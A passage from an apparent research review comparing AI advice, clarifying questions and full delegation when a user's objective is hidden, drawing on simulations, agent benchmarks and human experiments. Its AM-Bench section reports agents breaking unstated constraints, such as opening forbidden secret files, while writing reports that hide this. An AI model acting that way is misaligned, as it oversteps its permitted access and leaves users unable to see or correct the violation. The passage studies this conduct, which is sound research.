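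In the day trip example, suppose a suggestion is 0.1 better than the traveller's own choice 60% of the time and 0.1 worse the rest of the time. If the assistant carries out every suggestion without asking, the average gain is 0.02. If it only makes suggestions, the traveller accepts 88% of the good ones and 12% of the bad ones, and the average gain is 0.048.

If the traveller judges suggestions as unreliably as they choose places, β₂ is also 2. They then accept 55% of the good suggestions and 45% of the bad ones. The average gain is 0.015, less than the gain from acting at once. In this example, good suggestions are better than the traveller's own choice by the same amount that bad ones are worse. In such cases, advice is better than acting at once only if the traveller judges suggestions correctly more often than the assistant makes good ones. The off-switch game has a similar condition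 for consulting a noisily rational person.

Two findings support the explanation. The assistant learned the traveller's tastes only slightly better by advising than by the other methods, and De Peuter and Kaski consider this difference too small to explain the better trips. They also compared advice with an automated planner that had already watched 30 of the traveller's decisions, and they did not count those decisions in the comparison. Advice still overtook the planner after about 10 changes to the trip.

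But the simulation builds in much of what helps people reject bad advice. The simulated people know exactly what they want and judge each suggestion by that standard. They also behave according to the assistant's model of humans, except in one setting of the day trip. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens if this model is wrong, and that some biases could lead people to accept bad advice. They tuned the travellers' reliability so that the travellers would benefit from help. This excluded people who hardly need help, though it did not favour advice over other kinds of help.

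The shop experiment comes closest to testing a wrong model of the user. When the assistant assumed that all users were unbiased, all were optimistic or all were pessimistic, the score with advice fell from 185.5 to between 173.3 and 179.9. That is still above the best automated result of 165.6, but only one setting of the model was wrong. Larger errors can make help worse than no help, as in the bandit game of Chan and colleagues.

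The way the assistant stored its beliefs also put automation at a disadvantage. In the day trip, it kept 1,024 possible descriptions of the traveller and never replaced them with new ones. Interests in 20 topics alone allow more than a million combinations, so the correct description was probably missing. Late in the task, all the methods assigned high probability to descriptions that were still quite wrong. A traveller can reject a suggestion based on such an error, whereas an automated planner acts on the error. Better inference might therefore reduce the advantage of advice, although any assistant for real people will also have incomplete information about them.

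The rival methods also may not have been the strongest possible. De Peuter and Kaski built them all within their own framework, using partial automation to represent earlier work on assistance games. In the shop experiment, partial automation planned only four days ahead and assigned no value to anything after that. It may therefore have undervalued a human decision that would have provided useful information for the remaining weeks. AssistanceZero, a much stronger form of partial delegation, came later.

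De Peuter and Kaski assume that travellers who refuse distant places are making a mistake, so the hybrid gets credit for adding those places anyway. But a real traveller may simply dislike walking, in which case adding the places would override the person's actual objective, while an assistant that only gave advice would still let the traveller refuse.

### When the best action is bad advice

An adviser has to predict what the person will do next, even if it knows exactly what they want. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example in which recommending the best actions leaves the person worse off than getting no help would.

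Their example is like a walk with two forks. Going left at the first fork leads to a pleasant view worth 0.5. Going right leads to a second fork, where right is worth 1 and left is worth −1. An inexperienced walker goes left at the first fork and would choose at random at the second, so without help the walk is worth 0.5.

The best route is to go right twice. Suppose an adviser recommends this and the walker follows each recommendation with probability α. The walk is then worth

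(1 − α)/2 + α²

on average. This is more than 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25 it is about 0.44, because the walker sometimes follows the first recommendation and then ignores the second. An adviser that knows this should recommend the modest view to anyone who follows less than half of its advice. If the AI controlled the whole walk, it would simply take the best route and earn 1.

Dieckow and Murena prove that advice adjusted to the user's behaviour never does worse than no advice, provided the assistant knows that behaviour. They designed an assistant that infers how often the user accepts advice and what the user does after rejecting it. In a simulated navigation task, users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, and this assistant did significantly better than one that always recommended the best action for the task. Estimation errors reduced performance most when an assistant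 greatly overestimated how often the user would accept advice.

The goal in the navigation task is known: to reach a target quickly. Simulated people are drawn to some landmarks and avoid others, and the assistant treats these tendencies as something to work around. But a tourist might be walking in order to see the landmarks. The result therefore identifies such tendencies as something an adviser has to learn in addition to the hidden objective, but does not show that it can learn both at once.

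Their model builds on *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). That paper proves that for any level of adherence strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a task in which recommending the best policy, without adjusting for adherence, is worse than current practice by any chosen amount. Ignoring partial adherence also did harm in a simulation of machine maintenance, where it reduced the total reward by up to 13.34% compared with the best advice. No adjustment was necessary once people followed at least 88% of recommendations.

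Real adherence can be much lower. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2020 field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. They also point out that the adviser can ignore this problem if no decision affects later ones, because the best action is then also the best advice. For example, an adviser needs to predict someone's later choices when helping them plan a whole trip, but not when helping them choose a single museum ticket.

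*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of giving no advice. The adviser incurs a small penalty for each suggestion, so it gives advice only when the expected benefit is large enough. The paper tests this in a simple version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. The simulated players followed 90% of most kinds of advice, but only 70% of advice to climb steeply.

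With a penalty of 0.3, where a star is worth 1, Chen and colleagues' adviser mostly left a star-collecting player alone where the map had many stars and few walls, and a cautious player alone where it had many walls and few stars. Taking its advice therefore requires less effort than taking advice from De Peuter and Kaski's adviser, which offers it at every step. But Chen and colleagues' adviser can observe the reward, so it can detect when a player is doing badly. If the objective is hidden, it is much harder to tell when the adviser should stay silent, because unusual choices may reflect unusual tastes.

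*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tests these ideas with real people in chess, although the objective there is known. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of different strengths continue. They used it to find the move that gives a particular player the best chance of winning. This move may differ from the choice of Stockfish, a chess engine that assumes perfect play afterwards. Twenty players then finished 600 games, each starting just after a move chosen by Stockfish, by the new method or by the model of an ordinary player.

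Below a rating of 2000, players did significantly better after moves chosen to suit them than after Stockfish's moves. Stronger players did equally well with both. Narayanan and colleagues had picked positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points at every level. The actual advantage was over 35 points for the weakest players and about zero for the strongest. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly for most people but estimated its size poorly, even though the model had learned from far more data than most assistants will have. The players could not refuse the moves, so the experiment did not test whether they would have accepted them as advice.

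### Good suggestions that are hard to judge

In De Peuter and Kaski's model, people find a large change as easy to judge as a small one, unless they have the anchoring bias. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, drop this assumption. A programmer may reject a sweeping revision of their code because checking it would take too long, even if it is an improvement. In their simulations, the probability that the person accepts a proposal is

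P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [gain − ρ × d²]))

where d is the distance between the proposal and the current version, ρ (rho) is how hard the person finds it to judge distant proposals, and κ (kappa) is how decisively they respond. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, a proposal with a gain of 3 has a 94% chance of acceptance at a distance of 1, but only a 14% chance at a distance of 4. Rejection still protects this person from bad proposals, but it also blocks many of the best ones.

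Zhu and colleagues designed an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each response. It had five proposals to lead a simulated person to one of four possible goals, without knowing which one they wanted. When distant proposals were hard to judge, it succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that also learned about the person but planned only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%, because it kept proposing large changes. An assistant with full knowledge of the person succeeded in 99%. Planning further ahead brought no advantage when proposals were easier to judge.

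Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the proposal that reveals most about how much a person can judge is one the person will probably reject. An adviser that aims for a high acceptance rate will therefore learn too little about the person, and the acceptance rate is a poor measure of the quality of its advice.

The experiments with simulated users did not compare advice with automation, but the model gives some indication of when advice loses its advantage. If a good result requires a large change that the person can't evaluate, the adviser has to divide it into smaller steps, which takes more of the person's time. This fails if the intermediate steps are unattractive, because the person will reject them too. An AI with full control could make the change at once, but if it had misunderstood the objective, the person would have just as much trouble judging the result.

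## Tests of current agents when part of the instructions is withheld

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant had an explicit model of its user and updated it after every decision, but agents built on language models mostly work from written instructions. Researchers test how these agents perform with a hidden objective by taking a task with a known correct outcome, removing part of the instructions, and comparing an agent that works alone with one that can ask questions. A second language model usually plays the user and answers from the complete instructions.

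The tests cover full delegation, in which the agent works alone, and partial delegation, in which it can ask questions. They do not cover advisory assistance, because the agent carries out the task in both cases.

### How LHAW removes information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from three existing task collections. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use connected tools and services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The researchers keep only tasks that current models do reasonably well with full instructions, so that later failures reflect the missing information.

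A language model splits the instructions into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It rates how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), both from 0 to 1. The priority for removal is

criticality × (1 − guessability)

A required name for the output file has a priority of 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An equally critical input file has a priority of 0.5 if the agent might find it by searching a folder.

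The pipeline then deletes one or two pieces. One spreadsheet task, for example, still asks for coloured header cells but no longer gives the colour. Some deletions create a different task instead of an incomplete one. If the original request was to find users aged 18 to 34, deleting the age range leaves "find all users", which is still a clear request. Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on each shortened version and discard those where every attempt reaches the same result and that result fulfils the shortened request. They call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary and some attempts succeed, and benign if the agent reliably fills it.

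Of the final 285 versions, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so the results show how agents handle gaps that often do harm, but not how often such gaps occur in ordinary requests.

### What a question is worth

A task on MCP-Atlas counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks with full instructions, which was guaranteed by how the tasks were selected. It solved 60.5% with one piece of the instructions missing and 38.7% with two. When it had a tool for asking the user questions, these rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%, gains of 13.2 and 41.9 points. Pu and colleagues suggest that the agent did at least as well with two pieces missing because the user had more to tell it. The difference between 73.7% and 80.6% may also be chance, since there were only 38 tasks with one piece missing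 and 62 with two.

The tool came with a notice that the task might lack critical information, so the gains come from both the warning and the ability to ask. People rarely give such a warning when they don't realise they have left something out.

| Model on MCP-Atlas | Solved without questions | Solved with questions | Runs with a question | Questions per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
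| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 6 |

The last column is the inverse of what Pu and colleagues call gain per question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, at 32 points each, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions for each additional task. A language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little, in 31% of such runs, though GPT-5.2 also did so in 21% of its runs. Across all models, the judge found too little asking in 26% of runs and in 48% of failed runs.

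The right number of questions depends on how much the person minds answering, as in the off-switch game. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, or that the user was waiting to answer. Claude asked the busy user 124 questions and the waiting user 266. Its average score on intermediate checks rose by 16.7 points with the busy user and by 25.6 points with the waiting one. The first 124 questions therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the other 142 added only about 0.06 each.

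Asking helped less on the other two collections. On TheAgentCompany, it added only 4 to 7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve. If an agent is allowed to ask but doesn't, the arrangement works much like full delegation.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures completion and compliance separately, because a person may care about what an agent does along the way as well as about the result. Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means that it broke none of the task's restrictions, such as a ban on opening private files. An agent must achieve both to succeed at a task.

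The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with one fully specified version and six incomplete ones. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its tool calls. They ran each of the 20 pairings three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

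| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated gain in success from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
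| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut task completion by 57.2 points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a constraint.

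A person who sees only the result may never notice this kind of error. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote identical reports in all 12 runs that Huang and colleagues compared, although it had opened secret material in only some of them. Advice would expose the error more readily, because the person would have to open the file themselves.

The 4.7% figure probably overstates how readily agents overstep. In a published example about scheduling a meeting, the version without constraints tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". The withheld rule prohibits that material, so an agent that followed its instructions would fail.

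Asking helps little with missing constraints because agents rarely realise that they should ask. A missing goal gets in the way of the work, but an agent can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing but in only 4.9% when the constraints were. Answers would have turned an estimated 65% of those 4.9% into successes, a gain of only about 3 percentage points across all runs with missing constraints.

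These gains are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success with full instructions. The formula assumes that an answer supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as if it had known this from the start. It also leaves out any violation that occurs before the agent asks. The assumption of a complete answer is especially generous for constraints, since an agent that asks about the format of a report is unlikely to learn which files are off limits. Even when a simulated user answered in LHAW, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 70% of the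 outcome-critical tasks on MCP-Atlas.

When agents' questions are answered, estimated success is higher for a missing goal (36.6%) than for an ambiguous one (31.6%), because an obvious gap prompts more questions. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can do more harm than an omission. When they deleted details from tasks in TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of them, but when they replaced the details with phrases such as "the file", it solved 19.2%. They suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

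How often an agent asks depends heavily on the harness. Averaged over the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Performance with full instructions is also a poor predictor of performance with incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates with full instructions and the two lowest with incomplete ones.

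### What to infer and what to ask

An agent that knows its user can fill some gaps in its instructions without asking. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, where the agent can read a log of 3,051 past events from a fictional user's life, such as reservations, purchases and workouts. Each missing detail either can be inferred from this log or is known only to the user. If the user asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant that is, but the agent has to ask about the time and the number of guests.

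Ning and colleagues scored the agent's questions as well as its results. Recall is the share of details known only to the user that the agent asks about. Precision is the share of its requests that cover such a detail for the first time. They also tested a separate phase in which the agent must look for gaps and ask about them before it starts.

| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
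|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with question phase | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with question phase | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Claude Opus 5 performed best of seven models when the test had no question phase. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in fewer than half of the tasks. It got 76.3% of the inferable choices right and 51.3% of those that required asking.

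Some errors were guesses, as when Qwen3.8-27B considered in its written reasoning whether to ask and then picked a value without asking, which it did often. In other cases, the agent didn't treat the missing detail as a choice. For example, one agent had to book a round trip without being given the dates and accepted the ones the app had already filled in.

The agents sent 2.3 times as many messages when the user's preferred option was unavailable, which fits AM-Bench's finding that agents ask about gaps that block their work. Knowing more about the user didn't help them notice other gaps. With the full log instead of no log, Qwen3.8-27B asked fewer unnecessary questions, but its recall also fell, from 33.6% to 21.2%. An assistant that has watched someone for years may therefore become less likely to ask about something that has changed.

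The question phase made Claude Sonnet 5 much more successful, but the model sent about eight more messages for each additional task it got right. The phase is therefore worthwhile if a wrong result is worse for the user than answering eight messages. Judging by the recall and precision figures, the model also made about one unnecessary request per task, up from 0.15.

An agent can get the right result without understanding what the user wanted. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents pick the item on a website that a user means, based partly on first-person images. On tasks designed to require asking the user a question, four models picked the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, the agent chose while at least two interpretations were still open, and it had received an answer that settled the matter in only 3. Ning and colleagues make such luck less likely by choosing details that differ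 from the app's default where possible.

### Can agents learn when to ask?

A test in engineering design found the same trade-off as iPrefBench. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent works from an engineer's written brief to set up topology optimization, a way of computing where a structure needs material. When allowed to ask questions, the agent corrected all six remaining misreadings but also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. The researchers then allowed questions only about details that the agent had marked as assumptions. This removed the unnecessary questions but lost three correct results, because the agent failed to ask about assumptions it had marked.

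Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability a separate model assigns to the correct answer, and the other on whether the query was ambiguous. Although smaller, the trained model outperformed the best existing method on three sets of questions.

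Training also helped in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), where the agent discovers obstacles only as it works. When leading models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they all achieved only a fraction of their full-information performance. Training a fairly small model on the quality of its requests improved both the requests and the results, and the improvement carried over between coding and database tasks. Such training should aim for well-chosen questions rather than frequent ones. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask at similar rates can differ substantially in how accurately they judge whether a question is necessary.

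These tests mostly leave out the attention and time that even a good question takes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several tasks, where a question about one task uses attention that another may need. An agent can save that attention by searching for the answer itself, or reduce the delay by continuing with other work while it waits. It can also state an assumption and go ahead, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts separately from asking and from failing to notice that information is missing. The person can check the assumption afterwards, but that is too late if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

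### Simulated users and tacit objectives

Tests with simulated users make asking look easier than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative, gave complete information earlier and objected less often when the agent made a mistake. Agents also succeeded more often with the models than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

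*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were about twice as likely as people to include a polite phrase in a message. But simulators differ in how closely they match people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated replies with real ones from chatbot conversations. People objected more often after the chatbot had challenged their position than after it had endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator objected equally often in both cases, while another and two Claude-based simulators came close to the human pattern.

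Tests that script the user's answers don't test tacit objectives, however realistic the simulated user is. The simulated user in LHAW has the deleted words, and the one in iPrefBench has a written profile. Even the people in the study by Zhou and colleagues played customers whose goals they had read on a sheet. In each case the objective is unsaid but the user knows it, so they can state it if the agent asks the right question. People whose objective is tacit or not yet formed need drafts or options to react to, and a test that withholds text doesn't measure how well an agent learns from those reactions. It also counts any departure from the original instructions as a failure, even if a real person might have preferred the result.

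*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this because it used both simulated and real users. A user and an agent share a workspace where both can edit, search and send messages at any time. The tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data.

With simulated users, collaborative agents usually finished fewer tasks within the 30-step limit than agents working alone, but the best collaborative agents produced better results when they finished. Whether collaboration is better overall depends on how much unfinished tasks matter. Planning trips alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 99.0% of them, with an average quality of 0.577 out of 1. A collaborative version that first decided whether to act, send a message or wait finished 94.1%, with an average quality of 0.682. If unfinished trips count as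 zero, the collaborative version averages 0.64 and the version working alone averages 0.57. By the same measure, GPT-4o does better alone, averaging 0.52 compared with 0.49, because its collaborative version finished only 73.5% of trips, compared with 87.3% alone.

Shao and colleagues then had 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need work with the GPT-4o version in 150 sessions. Every session produced a result, because the people made sure it did. Participants preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone from the initial request in 86% of trips, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. These figures don't account for the effort people put in, and people may favour work they helped create. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of these sessions, but the models date from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better.

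Users were least satisfied with the collaboration on literature reviews, at 3.06 out of 5. They had strong preferences about how to organise the papers and often had to guide the agent step by step.

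## Experiments with people: advisers, delegates and teams

An experiment can compare people who have AI help with people working alone or with the AI working alone, and the two comparisons often give opposite results. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The AI's predictions helped people, but they would have done better to delegate the task to it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses this example and distinguishes augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

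### Do teams beat their better member?

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The review therefore mostly compares AI advice with no help and with full delegation, and its test of synergy compares advice with whichever of those two did better.

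The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is strict because it assumes that someone knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

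This average combines two opposite effects. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In a bird identification task by the researchers who ran the hotel review test, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the theory in which advice is safe only for someone who can recognise bad advice.

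The type of task also mattered. Teams lost value when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They appeared to gain value when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but this estimate comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether this works better.

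The review predates most research on generative AI, which seemed promising because it can create content. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI. AI agents find new experiments and extract the results, and the analysis updates as papers appear. In October 2026 it contained 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier review, but the pattern was the same. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most did not test the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20.

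Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results by both standards. Explanations were also associated with more augmentation, unlike in the earlier review. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for further experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The automated pipeline can also make mistakes. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and disagreed where it could not get the full text.

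Many of the experiments may also underestimate what practised teams can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn, for example by never telling them whether their decisions were right. There is tentative evidence that synergy was higher in the studies that gave this feedback.

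Most of these tasks, however, had a known right answer, which is the main limit on applying the results to a hidden objective. A hotel review is real or fake, and a bird belongs to one species. The researchers scored everyone against that answer, and the AI had usually learned from correctly labelled examples. An AI planning a holiday for someone whose tastes it doesn't know is in a much weaker position. The person is then more likely to be better at the task than the AI, and teams did best in that situation. But this is an extrapolation, since few of the experiments tested anything like it. It also fails if the person knows what they want but can't tell which option would provide it.

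### One assistant as adviser, coach and delegate

Most experiments test a single kind of help. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds on the same people, all using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 243 participants played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, so trades can make both sides better off. In each of three rounds, every player proposes one trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the game picks one of them at random.

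Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- The adviser recommends a trade or a response and gives its reasons. The player can send the recommendation, change it or ignore it.
- The coach waits until the player has drafted a move, then comments on the draft.
- The delegate chooses a move and carries it out. The player can read its reasons but can't change or veto the move.

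Players could also act without AI on any turn. Using the delegate meant fully delegating that turn, but on average players used it for 49% of their proposals and 26% of their responses, so few can have delegated the whole game. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having a delegate available, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it throughout.

Zhu and colleagues measured the total gain from trading as a share of the largest gain possible in that game:

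| Help available | Share of possible gain | Difference from no AI | Proposals made with AI | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 0.537 | – | – | 21% |
| Adviser | 0.543 | 0.006 | 55% | 44% |
| Coach | 0.563 | 0.026 | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | 0.084 | 49% | 19% |

Groups gained the most with the delegate and almost nothing with the adviser, but more than twice as many players preferred the adviser. One of them liked getting help with difficult decisions while keeping "full control".

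The evidence for the delegate's advantage is only moderately strong. The difference of 0.084 has a p-value of 0.03, which rises to 0.10 after correcting for tests of three kinds of help. The figure for play without AI comes from 72 groups of three in an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues checked that recruitment, pay and interface matched, but they did not randomly assign players to play with or without AI. The comparison between the delegate and the adviser, which differ by 0.078, is fairer in this respect because the same players tried both in random order.

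The adviser helped little, even though it used the same model and nearly the same prompt as the delegate. Zhu and colleagues point to how players handled its suggestions. The model tended to propose large, uneven trades that benefited both sides. The delegate sent these unchanged, but players sent the adviser's proposals unchanged only 71% of the time. In De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, the main strength of advice was that the person could reject suggestions. In this experiment, that ability seems to have removed good offers along with any bad ones.

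Some of the benefit went to people who did not use the delegate. Players who made all their own proposals in delegate games each earned 0.218 of the possible gain, compared with 0.201 for those who delegated at least one proposal and 0.179 for players in the earlier study, probably because they received better offers from the others. These differences are not statistically significant after correction. If the delegate does help partly by improving the offers everyone receives, it may do little for a person planning a holiday alone.

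### What the delegate already knew

The bargaining experiment provides little evidence about delegating to an agent that does not know the objective, because this agent was given it. The prompts in the paper's appendix list the player's own value for every colour of chip and instruct the agent to secure the largest possible surplus. The only values it lacked were those of the other players.

Suppose a red chip is worth 80 cents to a player and a blue one 30 cents. An agent that knows this might offer to trade six blue chips for four red ones, which would gain the player $1.40. An agent that has the two values reversed would offer six red chips for four blue ones, and the player would lose $3.60. A delegate would send that offer at once, while an adviser would first show it to the player, who would immediately see that it gives away their favourite chips. Players in the experiment had no errors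 of this kind to catch, so their interventions could do harm but had little chance to help.

The advantage of 0.078 is therefore best read as an estimate of what delegation can add once the agent knows the objective. Zhu and colleagues did not test how quickly that advantage shrinks as the agent's knowledge gets worse.

The players may also have wanted something that the score did not measure. The earlier study attributed people's low gains partly to a norm of fairness, which led them to swap one chip for one chip. A player might accept less money to make an even trade or to enjoy bargaining, but the agent's instructions mentioned neither preference. Still, participants earned a bonus that depended on their surplus, so money was at least part of their objective. Players may also have preferred the adviser out of caution. The players' instructions deliberately omitted the fact that the agent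 outperformed people at this game, and each player had at most nine chances to find out.

An experiment with the board game Diplomacy comes closer to a hidden objective. Seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a very high level, as an adviser to 41 people over 12 games. On each turn, players were randomly assigned to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

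Cicero was skilled at the game but had no access to the player's plans. When a player wanted an alliance with a neighbour, it sometimes recommended attacking that neighbour. Newcomers followed 32.6% of its suggested moves and experienced players only 6.4%. Both groups were even less likely to send its suggested messages unchanged, although they often sent reworded versions. Players still gained slightly more territory on turns when Cicero suggested moves, and the most when it suggested both moves and messages. Suggested messages alone brought no improvement.

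The mismatch did little harm because players could refuse the advice. If Cicero had carried out its own moves, it would have attacked the players' new allies. Gu and colleagues did not include a delegate, so the experiment can't show whether Cicero's stronger play would have made up for the broken alliances. It is also unclear why experienced players rejected more advice than newcomers. They may have needed it less, or they may have had more definite plans that it conflicted with.

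### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

Even when everyone agrees on the objective, people can fail to use all the information in advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI system's estimated probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI system had only the X-ray. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared every assessment with the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

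The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its estimates reduced the average distance between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18%, but the radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, the clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' judgment.

The average effect of zero combines gains and losses. AI advice helped when the system was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the system was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were undecided and harmed those who had already confidently ruled a condition out on their own. Extra information can't, on average, harm someone who combines it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been combining it wrongly.

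To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of the form

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

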